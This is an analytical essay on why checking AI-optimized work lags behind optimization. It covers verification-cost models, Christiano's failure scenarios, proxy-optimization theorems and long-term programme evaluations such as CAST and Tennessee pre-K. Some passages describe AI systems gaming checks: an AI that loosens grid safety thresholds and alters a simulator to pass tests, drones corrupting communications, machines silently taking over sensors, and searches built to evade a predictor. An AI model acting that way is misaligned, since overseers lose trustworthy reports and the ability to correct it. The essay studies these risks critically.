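Here S is the human checker's stock of relevant experience, and w(S) is the cost of the checker's time, which may depend on that experience. The feedback latency t_fb is the time until the true result is known. Experience appears in the denominator because an expert may foresee a result without waiting for it.

The cost of automating the task is

c_A = H / [K · (A + P)]

where H measures how complex the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the private knowledge that companies hold. As computing power and knowledge grow, c_A falls, but neither appears in the formula for c_H.

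Companies automate a task when c_A is lower than the human wage. They can afford to check the results when c_H is lower than the verification budget B, the most anyone will pay for a check. If c_A is below the wage but c_H is above B, a company can profit by using AI without checking the results. Catalini and colleagues call this combination the "Runaway Risk Zone".

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on latency. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour, S is 10, B is $1,000, and an AI agent can do either of two tasks for $5.

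- The first task is a piece of code whose tests finish in one minute. Checking it costs $100 × 1/60 ÷ 10, or about 17 cents.
- The second is a policy whose result takes five years, or 43,800 hours. Checking it costs $100 × 43,800 ÷ 10, or $438,000.

The two checks differ only in latency, but the second requires about 2.6 million times as much experience. With these numbers, people have enough experience to check any task whose result arrives within 100 hours, or just over four days. Checking the five-year task would take 438 times that much experience.

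The "measurability gap" is the share of all tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can understate the risk. Suppose AI can cheaply do six out of ten tasks and people can afford to check five, but only three tasks are in both groups. The gap is then one task in ten, even though AI can cheaply do three tasks that nobody can afford to check.

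Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, partly because computing power grows and partly because experience may shrink as AI takes over much of the ordinary work through which people gain it. In the simplified version of their model, experience settles at a level proportional to the total time people spend on measurable work and simulated practice. If measurable work falls from 40% of people's time to 10% while practice stays at 10%, experience eventually falls by 60%. At a fixed wage, every check then costs two and a half times as much. They cite a 2025 finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to others. This is consistent with the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that experienced checkers have become scarcer.

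### How much the model can support

Catalini and colleagues do not estimate S, B or the share of tasks in each zone from data, so they cannot say how large the gap is today or how fast it is growing. Some of the model's main results also follow closely from its assumptions. In the simplified version, a widening gap follows almost directly from assuming that enough computing power makes every task cheap to automate, while human experience limits checking.

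They conclude that checking is too expensive in most areas where feedback is slow, including macroeconomic policy, corporate strategy and venture capital. This follows from the formula only with further assumptions about the budget. In the illustration, the five-year check costs $438,000. If a training programme adds $60 million a year to earnings, less than 1% of one year's gain would cover that cost. The check is unaffordable only if nobody who would benefit from it is willing or able to pay. That may well be the case when the benefits are spread across many people, but then the obstacle is the difficulty of getting them to pay jointly as much as the slow feedback.

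The formula also multiplies the expert's cost by the latency, as though somebody had to pay for every hour of the wait. Catalini and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the expert is responsible for the outcome until the result is known. That fits an investor whose money is at stake, but an official evaluating a training programme can do other work between designing the study and analysing the data. Those two tasks might take 500 hours, which at $100 an hour costs $50,000. Collecting the data costs extra, but that cost depends more on how many people the study follows than on an expert's hourly rate.

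The more serious harm from waiting falls on the public, who live with a bad policy until the result arrives. Paying experts more does not shorten that wait. Under the formula, a large enough budget makes any finite delay affordable, although Catalini and colleagues say elsewhere that some tasks cannot be verified at any price.

Dividing by S means that an expert with twice the experience can check at half the cost if wages stay the same, which is also doubtful where feedback is slow. People learn to predict results by seeing many of them. A programmer may see thousands of test results in a month, while an official may see only a few ten-year results in a career. The 2014 NeurIPS reviewers were experts, yet their scores barely predicted how often other researchers would cite the accepted papers.

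Wages may also cancel the benefit of experience. Catalini and colleagues consider the case where the wage, w, is proportional to experience, S, raised to a power greater than one. If that power is 1.5, doubling experience makes each check 41% more expensive. They hold the wage fixed when they argue for training more checkers.

Latency is also the only one of the four steps that the formula includes directly. The formula has no term for the number of people in a study, the difficulty of estimating a counterfactual or disagreement about values. After ten years, the agency would have earnings records for the training programme and would still have to work out what the course had contributed, but the formula treats the true result as known by then. It may therefore overstate the cost of expert time and leave out much of the rest.

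Catalini and colleagues argue that a growing stock of unchecked work is avoidable if society expands checking along with AI. Simulated practice could replace some of the experience that people used to gain at work. Liability rules could make companies pay for the harm they cause, which would raise B. Better monitoring could shorten t_fb, and governments could fund public registries of outcomes so that different organizations learn from the same failures. They distrust the cheapest remedy, using AI to check AI, because they expect the checker to share the blind spots of the system it checks.

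For public policy, the registries look more promising than liability. A court would struggle to make anyone pay for a disappointing training policy without an estimate of the policy's effect, and that estimate is missing. A registry that followed trainees and comparable people for ten years would make each later evaluation cheaper. It could also show which early results had predicted lasting gains, but only after the ten years had passed.

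## The argument that optimizers search faster than measurers can add checks

A registry that takes ten years to fill is most useful if training providers in year ten still behave much as they did in year one. Christiano has argued that optimizers will change faster than people can track. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he contrasts persuading a voter, Bob, to support a candidate with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob, but not whether electing the candidate would lead to the kind of society he wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live good lives. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the difference, because it can try a huge number of strategies for anything that is quick to measure.

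### Patches that work for a while

Christiano expects people to respond sensibly at first, noticing when a proxy has gone wrong, improving it, and banning the worst abuses. The training agency might find that providers are enrolling people who already have job offers, and exclude those people from the count. If providers then start placing people in short temporary contracts, the agency can count placements after twelve months instead of three.

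Christiano thinks this stops working once the system is too complicated for people to reason about directly. They then have to choose their fixes by trial and error too, which requires some measure of whether a fix has worked. If the measure is the number of complaints, optimizers can lower it by discouraging people from complaining. He doesn't expect a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

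In 2021 he told a longer story in which society handles AI more competently than he expects. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine. People fix all of these problems by penalizing advisers for fraud discovered later, using corrected audit figures, adding satellites and other sensors, and auditing the auditors.

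These fixes work for a long time, but AI systems gradually take over designing and building most of the factories, sensors and regulations. Some AI auditors report no problems. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people understand. Eventually machines take control of the sensors, and no report shows it. Christiano argues that people can train a system to improve any measure they already have, but to create a new kind of measure, someone must first think of a harm that the existing ones don't capture. That was always slow, and by the end of the story it is far too slow to keep up with everything else. He offers the story as an informal sketch, and it assumes that alignment is harder than he believes.

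Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argues that AI could find loopholes in tax law, financial regulation and other legislation faster than institutions can close them. Tax particularly favours the optimizer because it can often calculate the tax due on a scheme from the text of the law, without trying the scheme. Legislators may have to pass a new law to close the loophole.

### How many harmful actions get through

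Whether measurers fall behind depends on how much each new check achieves. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an optimizer considers N possible actions and that a share h of them is harmful. The measurer has k checks. Each catches half of the harmful actions that reach it, and the checks are independent, meaning that an action that has passed one check is no more likely to pass the next. The expected number of harmful actions that pass every check is

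N · h / 2ᵏ

If the optimizer searches one million actions and 1% are harmful, there are 10,000 harmful actions, and 14 checks leave fewer than one undetected on average. If the optimizer then searches a hundred times as many actions, about seven more checks restore the same protection.

Now suppose that 0.1% of the harmful actions lie in a shared blind spot, like the jobs that trainees take from other applicants.

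| Actions searched | Checks | Harmful actions left if all checks are independent | Harmful actions left with a 0.1% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| 100 million | 14 | 61 | 1,061 |
| 100 million | 21 | 0.5 | 1,000.5 |

If the checks are independent, the measurer has a large advantage, because one new check makes up for a doubling of the search. The measurer still falls behind if it adds checks too slowly. For example, if the search doubles every year and a new check takes two years to develop, the number of harmful actions that get through grows 32-fold in ten years. If the checks share a blind spot, adding more of the same kind does almost nothing, and the number of harmful actions that get through grows in proportion to the search.

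A harmful action that passes the checks matters only if the optimizer chooses it. Optimizers pick the action with the highest score. If doing harm also raises the score, as taking jobs from other applicants raises a placement rate, the optimizer may choose a harmful action even when only one passes. An optimizer that picked at random among the passing actions in the first row, where about 990,000 harmless actions are also available, would choose a harmful one about once in 100,000 times.

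Real checks also reject good actions. If each check independently rejects 5% of them, 21 checks reject about two-thirds. A measurer that adds a check for every new trick will therefore lose much of what it wanted from the optimizer.

The assumption that checks fail independently is hard to satisfy even without a blind spot, because the optimizer is partly searching for actions that all the checks miss. If inspectors visit half of all courses on randomly chosen days, they might catch half of the providers that cheat. But if they always visit on Mondays, providers can learn to cheat on other days, and a second inspector who also visits on Mondays won't catch them either.

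### Using the same data again and again

The optimizer can also make a check unreliable by using it often. Suppose an agency keeps 10,000 past cases secret and uses them to score rules for predicting which trainees will find work. Half of the trainees in these cases found work, and nothing in their applications predicts which half. A developer submits sets of random guesses, learns only each set's overall score, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and combines them all by majority vote. The combined rule will score about 60% on the secret cases after 1,000 submissions and about 79% after 10,000, but it will still be right only half the time on new cases.

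The agency can slow this down by adding a little random noise to each score. Mathematicians have shown that the number of questions the agency can safely answer from a dataset then grows roughly with the square of the dataset's size, instead of in proportion to it. There are theoretical reasons to think that practical methods can't do much better if the developer chooses each question in light of earlier answers. Testing on new cases would solve the problem, but if the outcome is earnings after ten years, the agency has to wait ten years for each new set.

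### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when optimizing an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and more of each is better, but the proxy includes only J of them, where J < L. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

Under their first theorem, if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because the optimizer could otherwise reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

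They give the example of a website that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, and the limit on resources is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose that the proxy includes only A and B, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The optimizer ends with A and B at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. If the website began with values of 3, 3, 6 and 6, its total has fallen from 18. If it began with 1, 1, 3 and 3, its total has risen from 8, even though diversity and well-being have fallen to zero.

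The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below any given level of utility. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't ensure any loss if the omitted attributes can't fall very far, as in the second starting state above. It is also too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lowest value, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

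Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, under which optimizing the proxy to the limit leaves people worse off than they were at the start. Some omitted attribute must be above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum must be worse than today. The website meets this condition if it starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, because that total of 18 is higher than the best total it can reach without any diversity, about 17.3. It doesn't meet the condition if it starts at 1, 1, 3 and 3, a total of only 8.

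Actual Balance seems plausible for a society that has a reasonable mixture of good things. But the theorem also requires an optimizer powerful enough to take resources away from whatever the proxy omits. A single training provider can harm some other applicants without coming close to eliminating their chances of work. The theorem applies better to a whole economy of optimizers, or to one AI system that controls a great deal.

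Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run and don't show how quickly the harm occurs. They show that a fixed proxy can fail, but not whether people could replace it in time.

### Revising the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who sees the state of the world at regular intervals and can then keep the proxy, change it or switch the optimizer off. In the worst case, the optimizer might still destroy an attribute the proxy omits in exchange for a tiny improvement in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch the optimizer off immediately and gain nothing.

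They therefore assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as is needed to improve the proxy. The person can then choose attributes by their sensitivity, which is how much utility a small amount of resources would produce if spent on a given attribute. A proxy made up of the attributes with the highest sensitivities guarantees an improvement, as long as the world stays close enough to its present state. In the website example, when revenue and engagement are at 3 and diversity and well-being are at 6, the proxy should include revenue and engagement. Once those two overtake diversity and well-being, the person has to change the proxy.

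This gives an exact condition on the race between optimizer and measurer. If the optimizer changes the world at a speed of at most ε, the person revises the proxy every δ units of time, and the proxy stays reliable within a distance r of the current state, then improvement is guaranteed if

ε · δ < r

Suppose r is 10 units. If the optimizer moves the world by one unit a month, the person has to revise the proxy within ten months. If it moves ten times as fast, the person has one month. If the person needs ten years to see the results, the optimizer must move more slowly than one unit a year.

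The guarantee depends on the person seeing everything that matters at each revision. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure all of those things, and that calculating sensitivities also requires knowing true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a stronger result, in which repeated revision leads to the best possible state. But it also requires the optimizer to hold every omitted attribute constant, which is hard to enforce for attributes nobody can measure.

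Neth suggests a more modest approach, in which people optimize the best proxy they have, stop if they notice things getting worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires only a general sense of whether life is improving or deteriorating, which Neth considers a plausible basis for public policy. The approach works much less well when people are slow to notice a change. An optimizer moving at one unit a month will have moved 120 units before anyone sees a ten-year result, and if a small loss is spread over millions of people, they may never clearly sense that anything is wrong.

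### Too many failures to list

People might avoid the race by ruling out bad actions beforehand, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that there are too many possible failures to identify in advance. They agree that people can usually patch a proxy against a particular failure once they have identified it.

One example is an AI system that manages software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on few outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the system loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An incompetent system would be much safer, because it would struggle to get its software changes accepted.

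They also derive a minimum for how much information a safe proxy must contain:

I ≥ (1/p) · D

Here I is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about what people want, and p is the highest chance a capable system has of bringing about any one outcome. D is larger when optimizing an arbitrary goal is less likely to produce acceptable results. The factor 1/p appears because a safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify alternatives.

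Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding system might take terabytes, and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem's minimum size for the proxy depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured. If p is one in a million, acceptable performance is 0.5 on their scale, and optimizing an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.001, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. For D alone to reach a terabyte, optimizing an arbitrary goal would have to achieve less than one part in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The proxy may need to be much larger than the minimum, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

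The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. In practice, people generalize from one case to others. After one provider invents placements, an agency can ban all false reporting without listing every possible false report. Marklund and colleagues extend their result to groups of similar outcomes, where learning about one member reveals the value of the whole group. They argue that the requirement stays large if reaching any member of a group is about as hard as reaching a particular one. But the extension still assumes that learning about one group reveals nothing about the others, so it doesn't cover principles as broad as a ban on deception.

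Their own remedy is to limit the optimizer. They prove that for any amount of information, however small, optimizing some proxy to some degree does better than using no information. In AI training, developers can apply such a limit by keeping a system close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping training early. An agency could similarly limit how much a provider may change its course each year. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right limit, and a stricter limit also gives up some of the benefit of a capable optimizer.

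### Choosing the highest score from a larger search

A larger search doesn't always do harm. If the proxy and the true result both follow normal distributions, as in the simple case described earlier, a larger search keeps improving the true result, though more slowly than it would with a perfect measure.

Reddy M and Karmakar calculate how much more searching an imperfect proxy requires. To match a perfect measure applied to N candidates, a proxy that has correlation ρ with the true result needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates when N is very large. With a correlation of 0.5, that is N⁴. They find that the formula greatly overstates the number needed for smaller searches. To match the best of 16 at that correlation, the formula gives 65,536 candidates, but an exact calculation gives a little under 3,000.

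The result can be very different if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error. The error is always at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x³. Across all candidates, the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.76, which would be unusually high for a social measure. The table gives the average true value of the highest-scoring candidate under this proxy and under one with the same correlation but normally distributed errors.

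| Candidates | Perfect measure | Normal errors | Occasional enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.7 | 0.04 |

With ten candidates, the two imperfect proxies are almost equally good. With a million, the largest error is likely to be around 100, while the best true value is only about 5. The candidate with the largest error then wins, and its true value is close to that of a randomly chosen candidate. Testing this proxy on ordinary providers would have given an agency little warning of this failure.

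It is hard to know which case applies to a social measure. A provider that invents placements can claim almost any number of them, which suggests the error could be enormous. But a placement rate can't exceed 100%, so the error in the rate is limited. The agency still can't use that limit to tell an excellent provider from a dishonest one when both report 95%.

Discounting every provider's score doesn't help either. Reddy M and Karmakar point out that if a correction leaves the candidates in the same order, the same one still wins. When they corrected an AI judge's scores this way, its average error fell by about 30%, but it overrated the most misleading programs even more.

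Testing the candidates that the predictor rated highest did help in their experiments. In each round, they ran the 32 programs with the highest predicted scores and used the results to retrain the predictor. Over ten rounds, the true score of the top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306. When they never retrained the predictor, it fell to 0.125. In another test, results from 150 programs chosen by the predictor improved it more than results from 1,500 random ones, because the chosen programs revealed the errors that mattered. They had no such advantage in a test on real code, where the predictor was too weak to choose informative programs.

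The researchers also tried three search methods designed to exploit the predictor. One detected each retraining and moved to programs the researchers had not yet tested. Against a fixed predictor, the methods ended with programs whose predicted scores were about 0.26 to 0.28 too high. With regular retraining, the excess was between zero and 0.04.

These results count against the claim that measurers must fall behind, because the retrained predictor kept up even with an opponent that was trying to evade it. But the researchers could find a program's true score by running it. An agency that tests its highest-rated providers in the same way has to wait ten years for each round and can correct errors only in the outcomes it records.

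### Would people notice and stop?

Christiano's critics doubt that people would let a bad measure do so much damage. One, comparing machine learning with the simplex algorithm, argues that people try a new method widely, notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s to solve optimization problems, used it to plan his own diet and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

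Dantzig could see that the computer's diet was absurd before he ate anything. If it had recommended a pleasant diet that slightly raised his risk of heart disease in thirty years, he might well have followed it. Another reader pointed out that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, while the systems in Christiano's scenario act on their own and could do harm before anyone notices. The diet is therefore good evidence that people catch obvious failures, but not that they catch slow or diffuse ones.

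Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected more broadly that such an exceptional claim needed much more evidence than an essay. He argued that new technology usually does more good than harm, and that AI should also give people better information to steer society with. Governments already regulate finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller harms than the ones Christiano describes. Ngo also doubted that competition would force institutions to hand control to optimizers. Large technology companies have huge cash reserves, and voters barely examine most laws, so neither companies nor politicians are under pressure to optimize a measure to the extreme. He also saw no reason to expect millions of optimizers to push in the same direction rather than largely cancel each other out.

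Christiano agreed that AI could bring enormous benefits, but replied that organizations with easily measured goals tend to be more successful and so control a growing share of resources, even if competition doesn't get stronger. Ngo answered that this holds only where success depends on people looking at simple measures. For example, a company that pursues revenue growth at any cost may go bankrupt before one that pursues sustainable growth.

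Ngo's distinction matters for the training agency. A provider that games its placement rate doesn't go bankrupt when its trainees' earnings disappoint ten years later, because the agency has already paid it. Rival providers don't always have opposing interests either, since they compete for trainees but would all benefit from a more lenient way of counting placements. Still, Ngo is right that the scenario requires regulators to keep paying for the wrong thing over a long period, and Christiano's essay doesn't establish how often that happens.

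### Do optimizers have to wait as well?

One argument is that slow feedback holds back optimizers as much as measurers, so neither can get far ahead of the other. Ngo asked how anyone could train an AI system on whether a certain kind of extortion would lead to an arrest months later. The system would need many attempts, and each would take months.

This reply works only for an optimizer that wants the real outcome rather than a proxy. A provider trying to raise its trainees' earnings over ten years learns no faster than the agency. But a provider that wants a high placement rate, which is a proxy for those earnings, gets its result three months after each course. If it tries a different approach at each of 20 sites and revises them every three months, it will have seen about 800 results before the agency learns the ten-year earnings of the first trainees.

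The reply is stronger when punishment for gaming is delayed. A provider that invents placements may have to wait years to discover whether auditors will catch it, and it can't safely experiment. The agency could hold back part of its payment until it has the ten-year earnings records. This would give all providers some reason to care about the later result, but it would also exclude small providers that can't wait ten years for their money.

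An optimizer that understands the system might also avoid waiting by predicting what auditors will do. Christiano thinks that AI systems trained on tasks lasting up to 100 days might learn to plan over 10,000 days. Ngo responded that a system that can apply skills from short tasks to long ones might also learn to pursue goals that are vague or hard to measure, as people do when they follow the spirit of an instruction. In that case, people could simply ask it to improve trainees' lives. Christiano accepted that this might happen and said it would be one way of solving the alignment problem. But he saw many ways a system could learn to plan further ahead while still pursuing the measure people had trained it on, and he considered the question wide open.

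## Whether real outcomes can be checked in time and credited to a cause

The training providers' head start over the agency matters less if the agency can reliably estimate early on what trainees will earn over ten years. Economists and medical researchers have spent decades working on how to estimate long-term outcomes early, and in several cases they have compared an early estimate with the eventual result.

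### Effects smaller than ordinary variation

Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns n people to a programme and another n to a comparison group. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome between individuals, and δ the programme's average effect. The measured difference between the two groups' averages varies by chance around the true effect, with a standard error of

σ · √(2/n)

At the usual 5% threshold, the evaluator counts a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, chance would push the measured difference below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

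n = 2 · 2.8² · σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

With σ at $15,000 and δ at $600, this gives the 10,000 people per group in the job-training example. If σ is 200 times δ, each group needs 640,000 people. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many, or 2.56 million per group.

Ratios of this size occur in practice. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 randomized online advertising campaigns on which large American retailers and brokerages had spent $2.8 million. A typical retailer's campaign cost 14 cents per person, and Lewis and Rao assume that half of every extra dollar of sales was gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise average sales per person over two weeks by 35 cents, from a base of about $7. But individual spending had a standard deviation of $75, or 214 times the effect. By the rule above, the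 retailer needs about 735,000 people in each group. With 100,000 in each, it would miss the effect about three times in four, even at a more lenient threshold than usual.

Those 735,000 people are only enough to tell a profitable campaign from one that had no effect. The campaign breaks even if it adds 28 cents per person, so telling a 25% return from breaking even means detecting a difference of seven cents. That difference is a fifth of the original effect, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people, about 18 million per group. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the published version of the study, reports that the median confidence interval for a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company that measured a 20% return could not rule out a loss of 30% or a gain of 70%.

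A company might try to avoid the expense of an experiment by comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't. Lewis and Rao explain why this can be far worse. An ad that costs half a cent per viewer and earns $30 from each extra sale breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. But companies aim ads at likely customers. If viewers were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than everyone else, that gap alone would be 600 times the break-even effect. Adding more people to the comparison would reduce random error but would not remove this bias.

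These results weaken Leike's argument from competition, which assumes that companies with worthless assessments would lose out. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar companies in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising. They would expect this if companies can't tell how much their advertising earns, because competition would then put little pressure on those that spend badly. They caution that their results may not hold for small companies or new products, where an ad might raise sales by a much larger proportion.

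Public programmes are often easier to measure than ads. A course that costs thousands of dollars per trainee must have a large effect to be worth running. Governments also hold tax and school records on whole populations, so following a million people may cost little more than following 10,000. Evaluators can also reduce the unexplained variation in earnings by adjusting for what people earned before the programme. If past earnings account for half of the variance in later earnings, the evaluator needs half as many people.

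Large populations help much less when a programme affects whole areas. To find out whether trainees take jobs from other applicants, the agency has to compare districts instead of individuals, and it has only 80. With 40 districts in each group, by the same rule, it can reliably detect only effects at least 63% as large as the standard deviation between districts. If that standard deviation is two percentage points of unemployment, the programme would have to change unemployment by about 1.3 points for the agency to detect the effect reliably.

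### A programme whose early results had the wrong sign

People who stop a trial early can draw the wrong conclusion from it, even if the trial is large enough. Tennessee pays for pre-kindergarten, a year of teaching for four-year-olds from low-income families before they start school. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 children who had applied to 79 sites with more applicants than places. The sites allocated places at random, offering one to 1,852 children and putting the other 1,138 on a waiting list. Because places were short, the researchers had a fair comparison without having to persuade parents to accept random assignment.

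The research team tested 1,076 of the children at the end of the pre-kindergarten year, and those who had attended did significantly better. Most of this advantage had disappeared by the end of kindergarten, a year later. In third grade, at about age nine, the children with offers scored lower than the control group on state tests of maths and science. By sixth grade, at about twelve, they scored lower in every subject tested, by 0.13 standard deviations in English, 0.18 in maths and 0.13 in science. About 23% of the children with offers had broken school rules, compared with 18.5% of the control group, and 11.7% were in special education, compared with 8.4%.

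These figures compare children by whether they received an offer. About 13% of those with offers never attended, and about a third of the control group got a place anyway. Durkin and colleagues estimate that the effect of attending was nearly twice as large, at 0.33 standard deviations in maths. When the groups' attendance rates differ by only 53 percentage points, a trial also needs about 3.6 times as many children to detect a given effect of attendance as it would if everyone did as assigned.

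The early tests covered only children whose parents had agreed to take part, but that same group also had negative results in sixth grade, when children with offers scored 0.11 standard deviations lower in maths. Comparing different children therefore doesn't seem to explain the change of sign. The tests also changed, from individual assessments by researchers to the state's own exams. That could affect how large the differences look, but it doesn't easily explain why they kept growing between third and sixth grade.

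Tennessee's programme had done well on the checks available earlier. It met nine of ten widely used quality standards, and its teachers were licensed and earned the same as other public-school teachers. Its first-year gains compared favourably with those in more than a dozen other states. An official who relied on these results would have had good reason to expand the programme.

The first children in the trial started pre-kindergarten in 2009, and the sixth-grade results came out in 2022. At 18,000 children a year, the programme would have admitted more than 200,000 others in the meantime. The researchers also lost one year of scores for each of the two groups of entrants because testing broke down when Tennessee changed its state exam.

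The sixth-grade results may not be final either. Durkin and colleagues describe the Perry Preschool and Abecedarian projects, small and intensive programmes whose benefits later appeared in employment, income and crime. A comparison of siblings found that Head Start, the federal preschool programme, improved adult outcomes even though its effect on test scores faded. Other researchers followed the same families for longer and found smaller adult benefits, along with mostly negative effects for children who had attended more recently. The oldest children in the Tennessee trial are only about 21, so their adult earnings could still contradict their sixth-grade scores.

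### Estimating nine years from eighteen months

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose a way to estimate a late result from several early ones. They need two sets of data. One is an experiment too recent to have late results. The other is a set of older records covering similar people, with both early and late results, although it need not show who took part in any programme. The method has three steps:

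1. Use the older records to find a formula that predicts the late result from the early results and people's backgrounds.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the comparison group from the average prediction for the programme group.

Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by four points and reading scores by two. In the older records, each extra point in maths goes with a chance of finishing high school that is 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a chance that is 1 percentage point higher. The estimated effect of smaller classes on finishing high school is therefore 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. The surrogate index is the late result predicted by combining the early results with these weights.

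The key assumption is surrogacy, which means that among people with the same early results and background, knowing who took part in the programme does not help predict the late result. This would fail if smaller classes also taught children to persist at difficult tasks, and persistence raised their chance of graduating without raising their scores. The method also assumes comparability, meaning that early results predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data.

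Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, the programme group had 4,405 people and the comparison group had 1,040. Researchers followed them for nine years (36 quarters). On average over that period, the programme raised the share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points and earnings by $249 a quarter.

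Athey and colleagues then set aside the late results from Riverside and built the index from 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had been in the programme there. Using only the first six quarters of data from Riverside, they estimated an employment effect of 6.1 points and an earnings effect of $239 a quarter. The programme's effect faded, so an evaluator who assumed that the first six quarters were typical would have estimated an employment effect of 11.7 points, nearly double the true figure.

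This was a somewhat easier test than predicting the distant future, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which contribute about two of the 6.4 points. The index still predicted the other 30 quarters well, implying an average effect of about 5.0 points when the actual effect was about 5.3.

An evaluator in 1990 may not have known when to trust the index. Its estimate was 1.1 points with one quarter of data, 3.3 with two, and 4.7 with four. The estimates settled between six and twelve quarters, but without the nine-year results an evaluator could not have been sure they would remain stable.

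Because Athey and colleagues had the late results, they could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy held up fairly well. After they accounted for six quarters of early results, the programme's remaining effect on employment was 0.4 points, well within the range of chance. Comparability did not hold, because employment over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early results and backgrounds, a gap three standard errors from zero. The estimate may have held up anyway because a gap that is the same for everyone in Riverside affects both groups there equally and cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one group's result from the other's.

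Eighteen months of records can't establish whether the programme helped unless the evaluator has some other reason to believe the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. Without surrogacy, the data are consistent with any employment effect between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4. Without comparability, the range is from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. Only late results can test the assumptions directly.

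Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a public library of indices of early results that have predicted long-term results in several studies. If six quarters of employment and earnings data predict the long-term effects of many training programmes, an agency could judge a similar new one in eighteen months. Their evidence comes from four places in one state that ran versions of the same programme. Goodhart's law also applies to an index, which might stop predicting long-term results once providers learned which early results it used.

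Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme shows how such a library could go wrong. Children who score well at five usually score well at twelve, so an index built from the early tests would almost certainly have predicted a benefit. The sixth-grade results suggest that the programme also affected the children in some way that those tests didn't capture.

### The heart drugs that passed the surrogate test

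Medicine has a deadlier example. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by giving 1,498 patients either one of the drugs or a placebo. It admitted only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed, so every patient had passed the surrogate test. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, apparently because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

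The irregular beats did predict death among untreated patients. But a measurement can predict an outcome without being a good way to change it, and the drugs affected survival by a second route. Surrogacy failed here in the same way as in the example of classes that teach persistence, except that here the second route did harm.

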